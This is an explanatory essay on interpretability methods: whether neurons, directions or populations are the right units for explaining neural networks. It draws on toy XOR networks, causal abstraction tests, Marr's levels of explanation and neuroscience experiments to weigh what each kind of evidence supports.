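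XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation can easily pass the test. A large language model handles far more varied inputs, which might rule out most of the alternatives. But a network larger than the XOR ones, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

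### When any algorithm fits

Researchers who start with an algorithm usually use causal abstraction. They match each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network's state. Then they run the network on one input, replace that part with its value from a second input, and check whether the output is what the algorithm predicts for the same swap. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the predictions are always right.

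In the four-neuron network, someone might claim that neuron 3 stands for "at least one input is on". If the input is (1, 0) and we replace neuron 3's activation with 0, its value for (0, 0), the claimed algorithm predicts that the network will answer no. But neuron 1 still adds 1 to the total, so the network answers yes. The claim fails on two of the 16 possible swaps. The swaps expose the second circuit, which nobody could have detected by running neurons 3 and 4 alone. They are therefore a better test than checking for correct answers, though all 159 placements that Méloux and colleagues found passed the swap test.

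The test also depends on what counts as a part of the network's state, which could be a neuron, a direction, or something more complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated a part can be, any network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they regard as reasonable. The test then can't rule out any algorithm.

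We can see how this happens in a layer that only stores a and b and leaves the XOR to later layers. A researcher is free to describe its four states by two new variables, one for whether the inputs differ and one for the value of a:

| Stored inputs | Do they differ? | Value of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 1 |
| 1, 1 | no | 1 |

Suppose the layer stores (1, 0), and the researcher wants to change "differ" from yes to no while keeping a at 1. According to the table, that means changing the stored inputs to (1, 1). The later layers then output no, which is correct. Every such swap works, so by this test the layer would count as having already computed XOR, even though it only stores the inputs.

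Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps. As the monkey with the button showed, no weighted sum of a and b can separate the yes cases from the no cases, so researchers using only linear maps would correctly reject the claim. But they might also miss features that the network does represent. For example, when two features share one dimension, a ReLU can recover both, while a linear readout can't. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be once researchers allow some nonlinear ones.

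Causal abstraction is seriously limited as a way to settle the dispute about units. Someone who assumes that features are directions can use it to test whether a particular direction carries a particular variable. But they can't use it to show that directions are the right unit, because the test is meaningful only under that assumption.

### Does there have to be one unit?

A network may not need a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different quantities but make identical predictions. They also describe a recent dispute about interventions on language models. Critics showed that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, which gives a false picture of how the model usually works. Part of the reply was that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control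 the model. This is a good answer if the goal is to control the model, but not if it is to learn what the model does without intervention.

The neuroscientist David Marr gave a more systematic reason for accepting several explanations. He distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate them with a cash register:

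- The computational level is what the system does and why. A cash register adds.
- The algorithmic level is how it represents the information and what steps it takes. It might use decimal numbers, add the last digits first and carry.
- The implementation level is what physically carries out the steps, such as gears or a silicon chip.

An algorithmic explanation of how a language model completes sentences grammatically might be that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks a matching verb. An implementational explanation would identify the set of neurons that represents the subject's number. He and colleagues argue that each level adds something that the others leave out. The levels also constrain one another. If a cash register has wheels with ten positions each, it probably isn't using Roman numerals. He and colleagues think that interpretability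 researchers have concentrated on implementation and neglected what problem a model is solving.

Marr's levels can settle some disputes about units. Engels and colleagues' circle of days describes how a language model represents the days of the week, and a list of the neurons that produce the circle describes the implementation, so there is no reason to choose between them. But the two XOR circuits can't be reconciled this way, because each is proposed as the algorithm that the network uses and is assigned to particular neurons.

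Other levels differ in the size of the parts. In *Mind Causality*, Rolls (2021) lists several for the brain, including ion channels, the firing of single neurons, the computations of populations, and behaviour. He argues that causes act within a level and not between levels, because events at different levels happen at the same time. When a computer adds two numbers, the current in its circuits and the addition are one process described in two ways, so the current doesn't come first and cause the addition.

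In a mouse's visual cortex, two cells could set off a whole ensemble. On Rolls's view, their firing caused other cells to fire some milliseconds later. We can also describe this as the population moving from one state to another, but it would be a mistake to treat the cells and the population as separate, competing causes. Other philosophers accept causes that cross levels. On either view, showing that a cell matters doesn't rule out that the population matters too.

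Mueller and colleagues are pluralists for more practical reasons. They consider both the goal of a study and how much work it takes to search for each kind of unit. A layer of 100 neurons has 100 single neurons to test but 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, or about 10³⁰. Directions can't be listed, so researchers have to train another tool to find them, and that tool can make mistakes. For that reason, they also want standard tests that compare different kinds of unit on equal terms.

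### What each kind of evidence supports

If several units can be legitimate, researchers need to be clear about what a given result shows. Hu and colleagues offer five principles for this. They begin by warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it. Morcos and colleagues found, for example, that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, so the same units would look more important under the first method.

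Their first principle is to treat the unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information without it. Someone who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough. The other four principles separate claims that people often run together:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
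|---|---|---|
| A decoder can read a variable from the unit | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Changing the information changes later activity or behaviour | The network uses it | What operation the unit performs |
| Changing the unit has the effects that a proposed operation predicts, and no others | The unit performs that operation | How it depends on other parts |
| Changing several parts, separately and together, has the predicted effects | The parts are organised in the proposed way | Whether this holds in other conditions or networks |
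| The explanation still holds in other tasks, training runs or networks | The explanation is at a stable level | Whether it applies outside the model |

Most studies of concept cells reach the first row, and the ablation of the bed unit reaches the second. The third row is much harder to reach. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain area disrupts the song at once, but the birds recover if the area is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing disrupts the song by disturbing other areas that receive signals from the silenced one, so the disruption doesn't show that the silenced area produces the song. In language models, removing an attention head can make it seem less important than it is, because later parts of the model partly make up for the loss.

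For the fourth row, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side can evidently hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have revealed this, just as ablating one pair of neurons in the XOR network would not have revealed that the other pair was a backup.

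The standard in the last row can favour a more abstract unit than the one a researcher started with. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes while the parts that carried it out changed. Similarly, different sparse autoencoders can find the same planes even when their individual features differ. But stability can't be the only standard, because the answers to some questions, such as how a particular crab will cope with hot water, depend on details that vary.

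The principles don't specify how large an effect has to be, and more than one explanation could satisfy all of them. They are more useful for identifying claims that go beyond their evidence than for choosing between two claims that stay within it.

Critics of pluralism can object that it lets researchers defend any choice of unit. If neurons suit one purpose and directions another, a researcher whose favourite unit fails a test can always say it was meant for another purpose. The risk is real, because networks are so complicated that almost any unit is useful for something. Even the transistors that tracked the brightness of the screen would help someone who only wanted to predict that brightness.

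Whatever its purpose, a description still has to pass the test for what it claims. Calling a transistor the Donkey Kong transistor implies that other games can run without it, and testing another game could disprove that. Neurons 3 and 4 are enough to answer XOR, but it would be wrong to say that the network relies on them alone. Researchers can also compare two units directly by using each to explain the same behaviour with the same number of parts, then testing both explanations on new interventions. The tests of necessity and sufficiency on groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could also be applied to dictionary features.

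Two explanations might still do equally well on every test. If they make the same predictions about every intervention, like the two formulations of mechanics, choosing the more convenient one does no harm. If they have only tied on the tests so far, Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simpler one is justified, since it could mean dismissing a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron.
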